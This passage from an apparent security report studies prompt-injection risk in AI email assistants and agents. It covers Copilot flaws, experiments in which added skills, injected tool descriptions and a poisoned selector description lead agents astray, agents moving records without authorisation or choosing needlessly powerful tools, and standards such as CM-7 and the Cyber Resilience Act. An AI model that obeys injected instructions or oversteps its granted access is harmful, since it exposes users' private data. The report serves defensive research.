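Copilot's long record of flaws is equally hard to interpret. Besides the flaws described above, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another in May 2026. Copilot may be unusually exposed, or it may only get the attention a well-known product attracts. The team that found EchoLeak returned to the same product for ReLeak, and Varonis moved from the consumer version to the business one.

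Microsoft says that EchoLeak affected no customers, but outsiders cannot check this. The attack email could also keep Copilot from naming it as a source, so an employee would have had little reason to report anything. These reports show that the attacks were possible, but the absence of known victims is only limited evidence that criminals did not use them.

Vendors also influence which flaws are recorded. ServiceNow called its defaults intended, so a study that counted published vulnerabilities would probably miss them. Google initially said the same and changed its position only after the researchers pressed it. Flaws that come from a default setting are more likely to go uncounted than coding errors, because the vendor can truthfully say that the program works as designed. Most of the finders also have a reason to look for flaws and to describe them as serious. Aim Security, Cato, Varonis,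 AppOmni and Truffle Security all sell or publish tools for the kind of problem they reported.

The most important gap for makers is that these cases don't show how often a count of routes raises false alarms. With hindsight, a careful analyst could have flagged every case here, but the count would also flag almost any assistant that reads email, searches private files and displays images, including many with no reported flaw. It therefore does not help a maker choose between two such designs. To measure the false alarm rate, researchers would have to publish the products they attacked without success, along with the attacks they tried and the time they spent. Companies rarely announce a search that found nothing, and none of these disclosures names a product that its authors tested without finding a flaw.

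## Experiments that add, move or remove capabilities

Controlled experiments can show how much one capability adds to the danger, because researchers change one feature, keep the rest the same, and count failed attacks as well as successful ones. Reports of flaws cannot show this because they leave out the failed attempts. In 2026, several teams ran such experiments on agents by adding skills, moving an attack from one part of the model's input to another, or hiding tools that a task did not need.

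### Adding two or three skills

*CoSA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new skills can make an agent break rules more often even if the agent gains no new access rights. The researchers collected between 49 and 73 skills from ClawHub for each of four kinds of work: recruiting, finance, IT and general business. Every skill had passed a scan for hidden instructions and unsafe code. They then wrote 72 ordinary requests for each kind of work, 288 in all, with rules about what the agent could disclose, change or run.

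The researchers designed the additions only after finalizing these tasks. A language model proposed skills that would fit in with the existing ones, and the researchers kept those in which the same scan found no attack. They added two skills to the recruiting set and three to each of the others, so no set grew by more than 5%. Some additions supplied a missing step, such as converting one skill's output into a form that another could use. Others changed how existing skills passed on results and decisions.

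An earlier test with existing skills shows how such combinations go wrong. One recruiting skill assessed a candidate, a second recommended the next stage, and a third could update the candidate's record. The agent treated the recommendation as approval and moved the candidate to a final interview, although nobody had authorised the change. In 60 tests of this kind, agents broke the rules 41 times with the full combination and five times with only one of its skills. They completed 55 tasks in each condition, so checking only task completion would not have revealed the difference. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce because the requests named the skills to use.

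In the main experiment, the agents chose their own skills. The researchers ran the 288 tasks with five models in three agent programs, making 4,320 runs with the original skills and 4,320 with the enlarged sets. A run counted as a violation only if the harm took place, for example if restricted data reached an unauthorised recipient. A language model read the record of each run to judge whether it had.

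| Agent program | Violations, original skills | Violations, enlarged sets | Smallest rise for a model (points) | Largest rise for a model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 31.94% | 54.24% | 9.72 | 28.13 |
| OpenHands | 40.07% | 66.11% | 14.58 | 34.72 |
| OpenCode | 33.06% | 55.00% | 8.33 | 32.29 |
| All | 35.02% | 58.45% | 8.33 | 34.72 |

Violations rose from 1,513 to 2,525, and the violation rate went up in all 15 pairings of model and program. GPT-5.6 had the smallest rise in each program but still broke the rules in about a third of its runs with the enlarged sets.

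The number of skills does not explain the rise. When the researchers added the same number of randomly chosen harmless skills in OpenClaw, the violation rate fell from 31.94% to 26.39%. Adding skills picked at random from the purpose-built candidates raised it to 43.40%, and adding the selected candidates raised it to 54.24%. Each control used only one random draw, so the drop may not be typical. Manadhata and Wing's total would rise in every case, including the one where violations fell. A customer who installs three popular skills may well see no increase in violations.

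Two simpler warning signs also failed to predict the rise in violations. A Cisco scanner that looks for dangerous combinations gave each set one severe warning before the additions and one after. How often agents opened the added skills was almost unrelated to the increase in the violation rate (a correlation of 0.06). A maker who wants to know an extension's effect has to run tasks with and without it.

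The experiment ran each task once in each condition, so some changes are due to chance. Of the matched pairs, 1,162 went from compliant to violating and 150 went the other way. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for a chain of skills behind each new violation, and it found one involving an added skill in all 1,162. That is hard to believe, since some of those runs probably changed for the same random reasons as the 150. The net rise of 1,012 violations does not depend on GPT-5's explanations.

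The researchers also built a guard that checks, before an agent sends data, changes a record or runs code, whether the information may go there and whether somebody approved that exact action. On the recruiting tasks in OpenClaw, it cut violations from 235 of 360 runs to 24, while the completion rate on permitted tasks fell from 66.67% to 65.00%. The guard blocked a forbidden action in 115 runs, which explains at most a little over half of the 211-run drop. The rest came from runs in which no effective risky action took place. With Qwen3.6, for example, violations fell to zero, but the guard blocked an action in only two runs.

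### The same attack in two places

Prompt injection benchmarks usually put the hostile instruction in one place, most often the data a tool returns, and report one attack success rate per model. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether that rate holds when the instruction arrives by another route.

The researchers used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while an attacker tries to divert them. The attacker controls one tool. The researchers added a hostile instruction either to that tool's results or to its description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. The wording of the instruction, the user's request, the other tools and the test for success were the same in both conditions. The table gives each model's average over the four kinds of task.

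| Model | Attack success, tool results | Attack success, tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

The route made a large difference for some models, although the averages are close. The attack worked more than eight times as often in descriptions as in results for Gemini-3-Flash, and more than eight times as often in results as in descriptions for GPT-4.1. Moving the attack changed the order of 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), so which of two models appeared safer often depended on where the testers had put the text.

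A success rate therefore applies only to the model, route and set of attacks tested. In these experiments, identical text had very different chances of success in two parts of the same model's input, so the probability in Manadhata and Wing's full risk estimate is not the same for every method. A maker cannot measure it once and multiply it by the attack surface total, because each route that outsiders can write to needs its own test.

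The right model for the email client would depend on whether customers can connect extensions. If they cannot, the maker writes every tool description, and strangers can reach the model only through tool results such as messages and web pages. Gemini-3-Flash then looks much safer than GPT-4.1, with an attack success rate of 8.8% against 54.9%. If customers can connect MCP servers, an attacker can publish one and use either its tool descriptions or its results, whichever works better. Gemini-3-Flash's rate is then 74.6% and GPT-4.1's is still 54.9%, so GPT-4.1 looks safer.

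For most models, testing only tool results did not miss a large weakness. It understated the higher of the two risks by a median of 1.4 percentage points, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the 9.1-point average. Those were also the only two models with a risk below 10% when the attack was in tool results, so a maker cannot tell from a low score whether its own model is one of the exceptions.

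A few tests may reveal which route is weaker. In 76.9% of the combinations of model and task type, the model's weaker route on the other three task types was also its weaker route on that one. Five paired trials per combination captured about three quarters of the benefit of testing both routes in full. Results for other models from the same company were a poor substitute.

Sakib and colleagues also tried three defences on banking tasks with three models.

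| Defence | Attack success, tool results | Attack success, tool descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking off tool results as data | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Hiding tools the task seems not to need | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request prevented about two fifths of attacks in tool results but had no effect on attacks in tool descriptions. A maker who tested only tool results would have missed this difference. Hiding tools stopped both kinds of attack, but the agents then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks.

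The study covers two routes and one style of attack text, so other wordings may favour different routes. In a smaller test with four models and four simple scenarios, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 were again more vulnerable through the same routes as above. Llama-3.3-70B reversed, with attacks succeeding 25% of the time in results and 75% in descriptions. The more vulnerable route can evidently depend on the tasks as well as the model, which is another reason for a maker to test with its own tasks and model.

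### Showing an agent only the next tool

Hiding tools can have smaller drawbacks if the program knows which tools the task requires. Iyer and Babu designed their count of risky tools, which appeared in the email client example, for a method called risk-aware causal gating. The method hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted source has authorised it.

Each tool has a contract that states what information it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The program keeps a list of facts established so far and searches for a chain of tools that leads from them to the user's goal. It prefers the chain with the lowest score:

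score = Σ cost + λ · Σ risk

Each tool adds 1 to a chain's score, plus λ times its risk weight. The risk weights are the same as before: 0 for reading, 1 for a reversible change and 4 for anything more serious. The maker chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risky tool. The default is 2. One high-risk tool adds 4λ for risk, so a safe chain that is five steps longer is preferred if λ is above 1.25.

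The program then shows the model only the tools for the next step, leaving out any risky tool that lacks the required authorisation. If no tools remain, the program shows the least risky tool that could obtain the authorisation, such as a confirmation step. If no such tool exists, it shows no risky tools and requests outside help.

Three formulas measure what remains exposed at each step:

- AS = the number of visible tools with medium or high risk
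- UE = the number of those tools whose authorisation is missing
- WAS = Σ risk over all visible tools

If the model can see tools for searching, updating calendar events and sending mail, then AS is 2 and WAS is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. Sending mail to a recipient nobody has confirmed also adds 1 to UE.

A program could score zero on all three by showing the model no tools, so Iyer and Babu added two checks for excessive blocking. Gold-tool exposure is the share of steps at which the model can see the tool it needs next. Among tasks that require an authorised action, the over-block rate is the share that fail because the program never showed the necessary tool.

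The test of the method used 182 simulated tasks and a catalogue of about 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. Each of these tasks was run with three versions of an injected instruction, giving 240 attacks. A simple program took the place of a model and obeyed every injected instruction that named a visible tool, which is the worst case for the defence.

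| Tools shown | Tasks completed | Risky tools visible per step (AS) | Weighted (WAS) | Unauthorised exposures per task (UE) | Attack success | Gold-tool exposure | Over-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Tools that could run now | 100% | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
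| Next step, ignoring risk | 100% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The number of visible tools can be a misleading way to judge a release. The keyword filter cut the number of visible risky tools by about 90%, from 26 to 2.66, but every attack still succeeded because the remaining tools included the ones the attackers wanted. The gate's results also depend on λ. At λ = 0.5, the gate blocked half of the tasks that needed an authorised action.

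No attack succeeded at λ = 2 because an agent cannot call a tool that the program withholds. It is more informative that the agent could still finish every task. Iyer and Babu repeated the attacks with seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model made the dangerous call in 25% of attacks when the program ignored risk, and in none with gating. The rate was the same for every model because 20 of the 80 tasks offered the dangerous tool at the moment of the attack. The test also forced models to pick a tool where the hosting service allowed it, so the 25% rate does not show how well they resist injection.

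The guarantee depends on where authorisations come from. When the researchers let injected text forge them, attack success returned to 25%. In the benchmark, reading an email can also mark the recipient as confirmed, using the message's verified details. In the email client, a stranger could become an approved recipient as soon as the assistant opened their message, and an injected instruction might add private data to the reply. Iyer and Babu accept that the method does not stop an authorised tool from being misused or an attacker from influencing what goes into the call. They wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and say the next step is to test the method on independent benchmarks such as AgentDojo.

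### Letting a model choose the tools

Writing a contract for every tool takes work, and a maker cannot do it for extensions it has never seen. A common alternative is a small model, called a selector or router, that reads the request and picks a few tools for the main agent. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, November 2026) compared ways of connecting agents to a simulated world of 12 MCP servers with 42 tools. The study mainly concerned cost and speed but included a small security pilot.

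The pilot tested one agent model, Qwen3.8-27B, on six tasks with hostile instructions in tool results, and ran each set-up 108 times. Attacks succeeded in 14.8% of runs when the agent saw every tool. The rate was 9.3% when the agent wrote short scripts that called the tools, but that difference could be due to chance. No attack succeeded when a selector also chose the tools in advance. In that set-up the agent saw about 2.4 tools on average, and the tool the attacker wanted was usually not among them.

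The 108 runs were repeats of six tasks, so a result of zero is weaker evidence than it would be from 108 independent runs, where it would mean that the true rate was probably below 3%. Only one style of attack worked in any set-up, and Rai wrote both the attacks and the defence.

Rai also found that an attacker can target the selector. One poisoned tool in the catalogue had a description instructing the selector to always choose it. A general language model acting as selector exposed that tool in all 39 tasks, and a selector trained to score each tool separately exposed it in 62% of tasks. The general model never exposed the tool with either of two milder descriptions. Rai concludes that nobody should treat a selector's choice as an authorisation. An analyst should count the selector as an entry point whenever outsiders can write tool descriptions, and should not assume that the small tool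 set protects against them.

Giving the agents a small set of tools did not make them less useful, whereas the tool filter in AgentDojo did. In the main study, Rai's trained selector exposed 2.6 tools on average and included every tool the task needed in 97.5% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B completed 98.3% of tasks with the selector and scripts, compared with 85.7% when it saw all the tools and made ordinary calls. With scripts but no selector it completed 99.2%, so most of the gain came from the scripts.

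The search that supplied the selector's candidates worked less well with a larger catalogue, finding the needed tools 65% of the time with 200 tools and 44% with 2,000. When the selection lacked a needed tool, the agent could search the whole catalogue again. This fallback kept the success rate high, but it makes the 2.4 visible tools the usual exposure and the full catalogue the worst case. A measurement taken before release should use the full catalogue unless the fallback is also restricted.

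### Picking a stronger tool than the task needs

An agent can misuse a powerful tool without any attacker. If two tools can do a job and the agent picks the one with wider access, a mistake or a later injection can do more harm. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents pick the tool with wider access when a narrower one would do.

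One experiment uses 544 scenarios, each with a request and six simulated tools. Three of the tools are standard, and three are stronger, meaning they have wider access or skip a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent is asked to change an employee's manager and can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. Any of the six tools can complete the task, so the agent never needs a stronger one. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The researchers counted how often an agent used a stronger tool before trying all three standard ones.

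Six of the 11 models used needlessly strong tools in more than 30% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Errors were the main trigger for several models. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce the use of such tools. It cut one small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of needlessly strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

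In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler remedy on the same scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. They compared the label with an instruction to use the least powerful tool, and with the label and instruction together. The table shows how often six of their eight models used a stronger tool too early and, in the last two columns, how often they finished the task without any stronger tool.

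| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished safely, neither | Finished safely, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
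| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Privilege labels alone cut early use of stronger tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, the largest drop being for Qwen3.5-397B. Labels of the same length that gave the tool's response time did not help any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege. Most of the effect remained in two small models when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers.

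The improvement is smaller than the fall in early use of stronger tools suggests. For Qwen3.5-397B, early use fell by 19.3 points, but use after trying all three standard tools rose by 15.1 points. The agent had only postponed using the stronger tool, although a second call to any standard tool would have worked. Labels and the instruction together did more to prevent the use of stronger tools. Even then, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the tasks without a stronger tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored low for a different reason. It usually stopped and reported the errors, which the study counts as not finishing.

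Parkinson and colleagues also ran their three small models in scenarios where no errors occurred. Qwen3-30B-A3B used a stronger tool in 6.1% of these scenarios, compared with 63.4% when errors occurred, and Qwen3-8B showed a similar gap. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% with or without errors. A developer who tests an assistant only while every service is working could therefore miss most of this behaviour in some models.

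*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates without any errors. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management, with 20 skills and about 60 tools in each area. The skills and tools have five privilege levels, which the models cannot see. In 600 tests, a model had to choose a skill for a request. In another 1,543, it received a skill's full instructions and had to choose tools that stayed within them.

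The ten models failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill tests and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool tests. They failed more often, up to 92% of the time, when a broad tool asked for fewer details than a narrow one. The fail rates include cases where a model chose nothing. GPT-5.4 failed the tool tests most often, but it chose excessive tools in only 43.8% of them, less often than any other model, and chose nothing in 22.8%. The benchmark also counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even one with little power, so the fail rates overstate how often models chose a dangerous tool.

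Both benchmarks support removing a broad tool from an assistant that also has a narrow tool for the same job. The models often did not use the narrow tool, and an instruction in the prompt made this less common but did not eliminate it. An analyst who sees both tools in an inventory might consider them redundant and assume that the assistant will use the narrow one.

### What a published rate says about one product

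All three studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used an unnecessarily strong tool in 2.6% of scenarios in the first study and 1.5% in the second, and chose excessive tools in 56.0% of the FORTIS tool tests. These figures are compatible because the tests define excess differently and offer different choices. However, a software maker could use them to support very different predictions of how the model would behave in an email client, depending on which figure it chose.

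The same test can also give different results when different teams run it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in Yang and colleagues' study and 12.9% when Parkinson and colleagues repeated it with the same scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that differences in how the models were run, including the order of the tools, may explain such gaps. A product differs from a benchmark in far more ways, so published rates should not be used in a release decision as estimates of the product's own rate.

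Comparisons within a study are more useful, and how far they generalize depends on what caused the difference. If a program withholds a tool and refuses calls to it, no model can use it, so that result holds for any product that enforces the same rule. The benefit of labels depended on the model's habits, but labels helped every model that often chose strong tools too early. The effect of moving an attack changed direction from model to model, so a maker can only learn it by testing.

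Such tests are affordable. Parkinson and colleagues paid about $118 for 13,600 runs on hosted models, less than a cent each, although each run lasted at most five turns. A software maker could build versions of its release with each new capability turned on and off, then give every version the same tasks. It would plant attacks everywhere outsiders can write, make some tools fail, and record how much ordinary work still gets done. This would measure each capability's effect in the product itself, alongside its contribution to the attack surface total.

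The number of runs limits what the maker can conclude. With 288 tasks per build and violation rates near 35%, the margin of error on the difference between two builds is about 8 points. That is enough to detect a rise as large as the one Zheng and colleagues found, but not one of 5 points. Running each task several times and using more varied tasks would help. Showing with 95% confidence that an attack works less than once in a thousand attempts takes far more runs, about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

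Customers can also invalidate a result after release by adding extensions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, adding two or three well-chosen skills raised the violation rate in every pairing of model and program. A maker cannot test every combination, but it can repeat its tests with the extensions most customers install and with a few designed to cause trouble. It would also need to do so whenever the provider replaces the model, because the new model could change the overall rate or which route is weaker.

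## Which capabilities should ship switched on: standards, law and vendor practice

After measuring what each capability adds to the attack surface, a software maker must decide which ones to turn on by default. US government standards, European law and two industry rules for agents bear on that decision. None of them lists assistant features to switch on or off, so the maker has to apply their general wording to its own product.

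### CM-7, clause by clause

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* contains the official text of CM-7, the least functionality control. CM-7 has two clauses and nine enhancements, which are stricter additions an organisation can adopt. NIST also publishes baselines, starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. STIGViewer's *Least Functionality* lists both clauses in all three baselines, and nist-mapper lists enhancements 1, 2 and 5 in the moderate and high baselines.

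Suppose a law firm uses Version 3 of the email client, in which the assistant can search mail, read a shared folder, send messages and fetch web pages. The table shows how each part of the control applies in this case.

| Part of CM-7 | What the organisation does | In the law firm's email client |
|---|---|---|
| Clause a | Provides only the capabilities essential to its mission | Keeps mail for its staff, and decides separately whether the assistant needs each function |
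| Clause b | Prohibits or restricts the functions, ports, protocols, software and services it has listed | Blocks web fetching by the assistant |
| 1. Periodic review | Looks for unnecessary or insecure functions and disables or removes them | Removes tools that nobody has used since the last review |
| 2. Program execution | Stops programs from running against its policies | Prevents the scripts in skills from starting automatically |
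| 3. Registration | Follows its own rules for registering functions and services | Records every connected MCP server |
| 4. Deny by exception | Allows all software except a list | Blocks extensions known to be harmful |
| 5. Allow by exception | Blocks all software except a list | Connects only approved MCP servers |
| 6. Confined environments | Runs certain user-installed software in isolation with few rights | Runs skill scripts in a sandbox |
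| 7. Protected environments | Runs compiled code in isolation and with approval if it lacks a warranty or source code | Has a named person approve each closed-source server |
| 8. Compiled code | Prohibits such code except for compelling needs | Bans closed-source servers from suppliers that offer no warranty |
| 9. Hardware | Prohibits unauthorised hardware | Has little bearing on an assistant |

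Enhancement 5, which allows only approved software, suits extensions better than enhancement 4, which blocks only forbidden software. Anyone can publish a new skill under a new name, so a list of forbidden skills is always out of date. NIST suggests checking approved software with digital signatures or hashes (short codes that change whenever a file changes), which would catch a skill whose files changed after approval. The same approach can cover user actions and websites, for example with a list of approved addresses for the fetch tool.

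NIST's commentary on the control also warns that providing several services from one component is convenient but riskier, and recommends a single function per component where feasible. An assistant that searches, sends and fetches combines several functions in one component. Separate assistants for reading and sending would follow the advice, as long as they cannot pass tasks to each other the way ServiceNow's agents could.

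CM-7 applies to the organisation that runs a system, but the maker decides whether its customers can comply. NIST supply chain guidance, reproduced on myctrl.tools, advises enterprises to choose components that let them specify least functionality. An email client with one switch for the whole assistant does not allow this, because a law firm cannot keep summaries and turn off sending.

Two neighbouring controls favour restrictive defaults. CM-6 requires an organisation to use the most restrictive settings that its work allows, and to document and approve any exceptions. This is easier if the assistant's tools start switched off, because the firm then decides on each exception as it enables a tool, instead of having to find every setting and turn it off. CM-4 requires the organisation to analyse a change for security effects before making it, and one of its enhancements calls for a separate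 test environment. An update that arrives with a new tool already working leaves no time for that analysis.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for agents

NIST is writing control overlays for AI, which select controls from its catalogue and adapt them to particular kinds of system. The agency set out the plan for a series of reports in January 2026. According to NIST (2026), IR 8605 will explain the method and four volumes will follow:

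| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using agents, singly and in groups |

NIST plans to release the agent volume last. It first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January plan moved the first two drafts to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026, and the final versions of all volumes to 2027 if resources allow.

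NIST's web page for the project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no draft of IR 8605 when the agency updated it on October 20, 2026. The update renamed the project because an executive order of September 29 has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The page still lists the planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents.

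The January outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, which includes CM-7 and three of its enhancements. The outline's sample controls for predictive AI include least privilege, configuration settings and impact analysis, but not CM-7. NIST says the list is incomplete, and the agent volume may treat CM-7 differently. No NIST overlay yet explains what counts as an essential capability for an agent, so a maker releasing an assistant in early 2027 will probably have to decide without that guidance.

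### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The law comes closer to regulating a maker's defaults. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its essential requirements include a secure default configuration and a way to reset the product to its original state, unless the maker of a tailor-made product and its business customer agree otherwise (Annex I, Part I, point 2(b)). Point 2(j), reprinted in Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025), requires makers to design products "to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces".

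Makers apply both points where relevant, based on a risk assessment, so neither completely bans shipping a risky feature switched on. A maker that considers a requirement inapplicable must justify this in the assessment and deal with any related risk in another way. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official guidance, adds that a maker cannot judge the risks by its own tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Expecting customers to use an assistant more if it can send mail from the first day would therefore be a weak justification for switching that feature on by default.

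Most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies from December 11, 2027. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on September 11, 2026. Fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A product already on the market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if the maker substantially modifies it after that date. According to the act's introduction, new features, such as a new input element, typically broaden the attack surface and so increase the risk.

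The European Commission's draft guidance, published in March 2026, suggests four things to consider when judging such changes, and an attack surface measurement helps with each.

| What the update may do | Matching part of the measurement | In the email client |
|---|---|---|
| Add ways in, such as interfaces, channels or outside dependencies | New channels and entry points | Version 1 connects to a model provider |
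| Make new attacks possible | New routes for data theft | Version 3 raises the count from 0 to 12 |
| Make known attacks more likely, for example by reducing the effort they take | Lower effort | Version 2 lowers the effort for searching from 4 to 1 |
| Increase the harm from known attacks | Higher damage potential | A hostile message that could alter a summary in Version 1 can affect a search of the whole mailbox in Version 2 |

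One of the Commission's examples, similar to the email client, is an application that organises a person's emails and documents and gains a function that analyses them, builds a profile of the user and decides what to show or suppress. The Commission treats this as a substantial modification because the original risk assessment did not account for it. The size of the change does not matter. The Commission also counts adding a "remember me" option at login as substantial, because it stores login tokens that an attacker could steal. Star, a technology consultancy, describes the same principle in its account of the new guidance.

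In another example, a maker sells a factory monitoring system with its automatic controls present but disabled. The original risk assessment covers turning them on later, along with the safeguards, so the Commission does not consider the product substantially modified when an update enables them. A maker could treat the email client's sending tool the same way, but only if it assesses the tool before the first release.

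The Commission adopted the final guidance on July 27, 2026. Orrick reports that the guidance treats versions of a program with different functions enabled as distinct products. Makers may reuse a risk assessment across a family of products only if the differences do not affect security. An edition of the email client with sending enabled would therefore need its own assessment.

### What the act leaves open

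The act mainly covers software that people install. Orrick notes that software users only access remotely regularly falls outside it. The web version of an email client may therefore not be covered, even if the desktop version is and has the same assistant. The act does cover remote processing if the maker is responsible for developing it and the product needs it to perform a function. It does not cover cloud services that the maker did not develop and is not responsible for, so a model hosted by another company may fall outside the act even though the email client that sends it mail is covered.

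Point 2(a) bans selling a product with a known exploitable vulnerability, which the Danish Standards document defines as one that an attacker could effectively use under practical operating conditions. Every current model is susceptible to prompt injection, and its makers know this, so a strict reading might exclude any assistant that reads mail from strangers. Under a more workable reading, the weakness is exploitable only when an attacker can gain something through it. Compliance would then depend on the product's default settings, because an assistant that can only display text gives an attacker much less than one that can search and send mail. Neither reading has official support yet.

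The Commission's guidance does not settle this. It notes the overlap with the EU's AI Act but leaves open whether later guidance will explain how the two laws fit together. Makers of products that the AI Act classes as high-risk must consider attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in their Cyber Resilience Act assessments, but an ordinary email assistant is unlikely to be in that class. The guidance is also not binding. A maker would gain a legal presumption of compliance by following a harmonised standard, but the EU had not formally cited any for the Cyber Resilience Act by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

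The annex also requires makers to provide security updates separately from updates that add functions, where technically feasible. A customer who does not want an assistant could then fix a flaw in the email client without also accepting Version 3's tools.

### Rules about which capabilities go together

Data theft through an assistant usually needs several functions at once. Two industry documents address such combinations, but CM-7 and the Cyber Resilience Act do not.

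The 2025 edition of OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* lists excessive agency, which lets a model do damage when its output is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it. OWASP traces it to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. In one example, an assistant summarises incoming mail through an extension that can also send messages. A hostile email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it.

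OWASP gives a remedy for each cause. The maker could use an extension that only reads mail (least functionality), log in to the mail service with read-only rights (least privilege), or have the user review and send every message the assistant drafts. The first two overlap on purpose, since read-only rights would still stop the attack if somebody later installed an extension that can send.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is a rule about combinations. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

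- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, such as a person approving its actions or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property is broader because it also covers changes that don't send data out.

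| Email client | Untrustworthy input | Private data | Changes or outside communication | Can run unsupervised under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Yes | Only the open message | No | Yes |
| Version 2, replies as plain text | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Version 2, replies load remote images | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version 3 without mailbox search or the shared folder | Yes | Only the open message | Yes | Yes |

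The last row shows that the rule, like the route count, does not cover fraudulent messages sent in the user's name. Willison raised this objection soon after Meta published the rule, noting that untrustworthy input and the power to change things can together do harm without any private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, so passing it is a minimum condition for a default and does not show that the default is safe.

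Because the rule applies to each session, a maker can put risky functions in separate sessions. The assistant could summarise strangers' mail in one session and draft a reply from the user's own notes in another that starts with an empty input. This works only if nothing carries over from the first session to the second. An assistant with a memory would carry over a stranger's instructions, as happened with the CoSnitch flaw in Copilot.

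### What vendors ship

Vendors have chosen very different defaults. The table lists each default as it was when the vendor introduced the feature or when researchers examined it, since vendors can change defaults with any update.

| Product and date | Default | Who can change it | What "off" does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows experimental agentic features, November 2025 | Off | An administrator of the computer, for all its users | Windows does not set up the separate accounts and workspace in which agents run |
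| Firefox AI controls, February 2026 | AI features available, with a switch to block them | The user | Blocks current and future generative AI features, but the program's code stays installed |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode, February 2026 | Off, so riskier tools stay available | The administrator of an organisation's account | Leaves live browsing and other tools as they were; turning the mode on restricts them |
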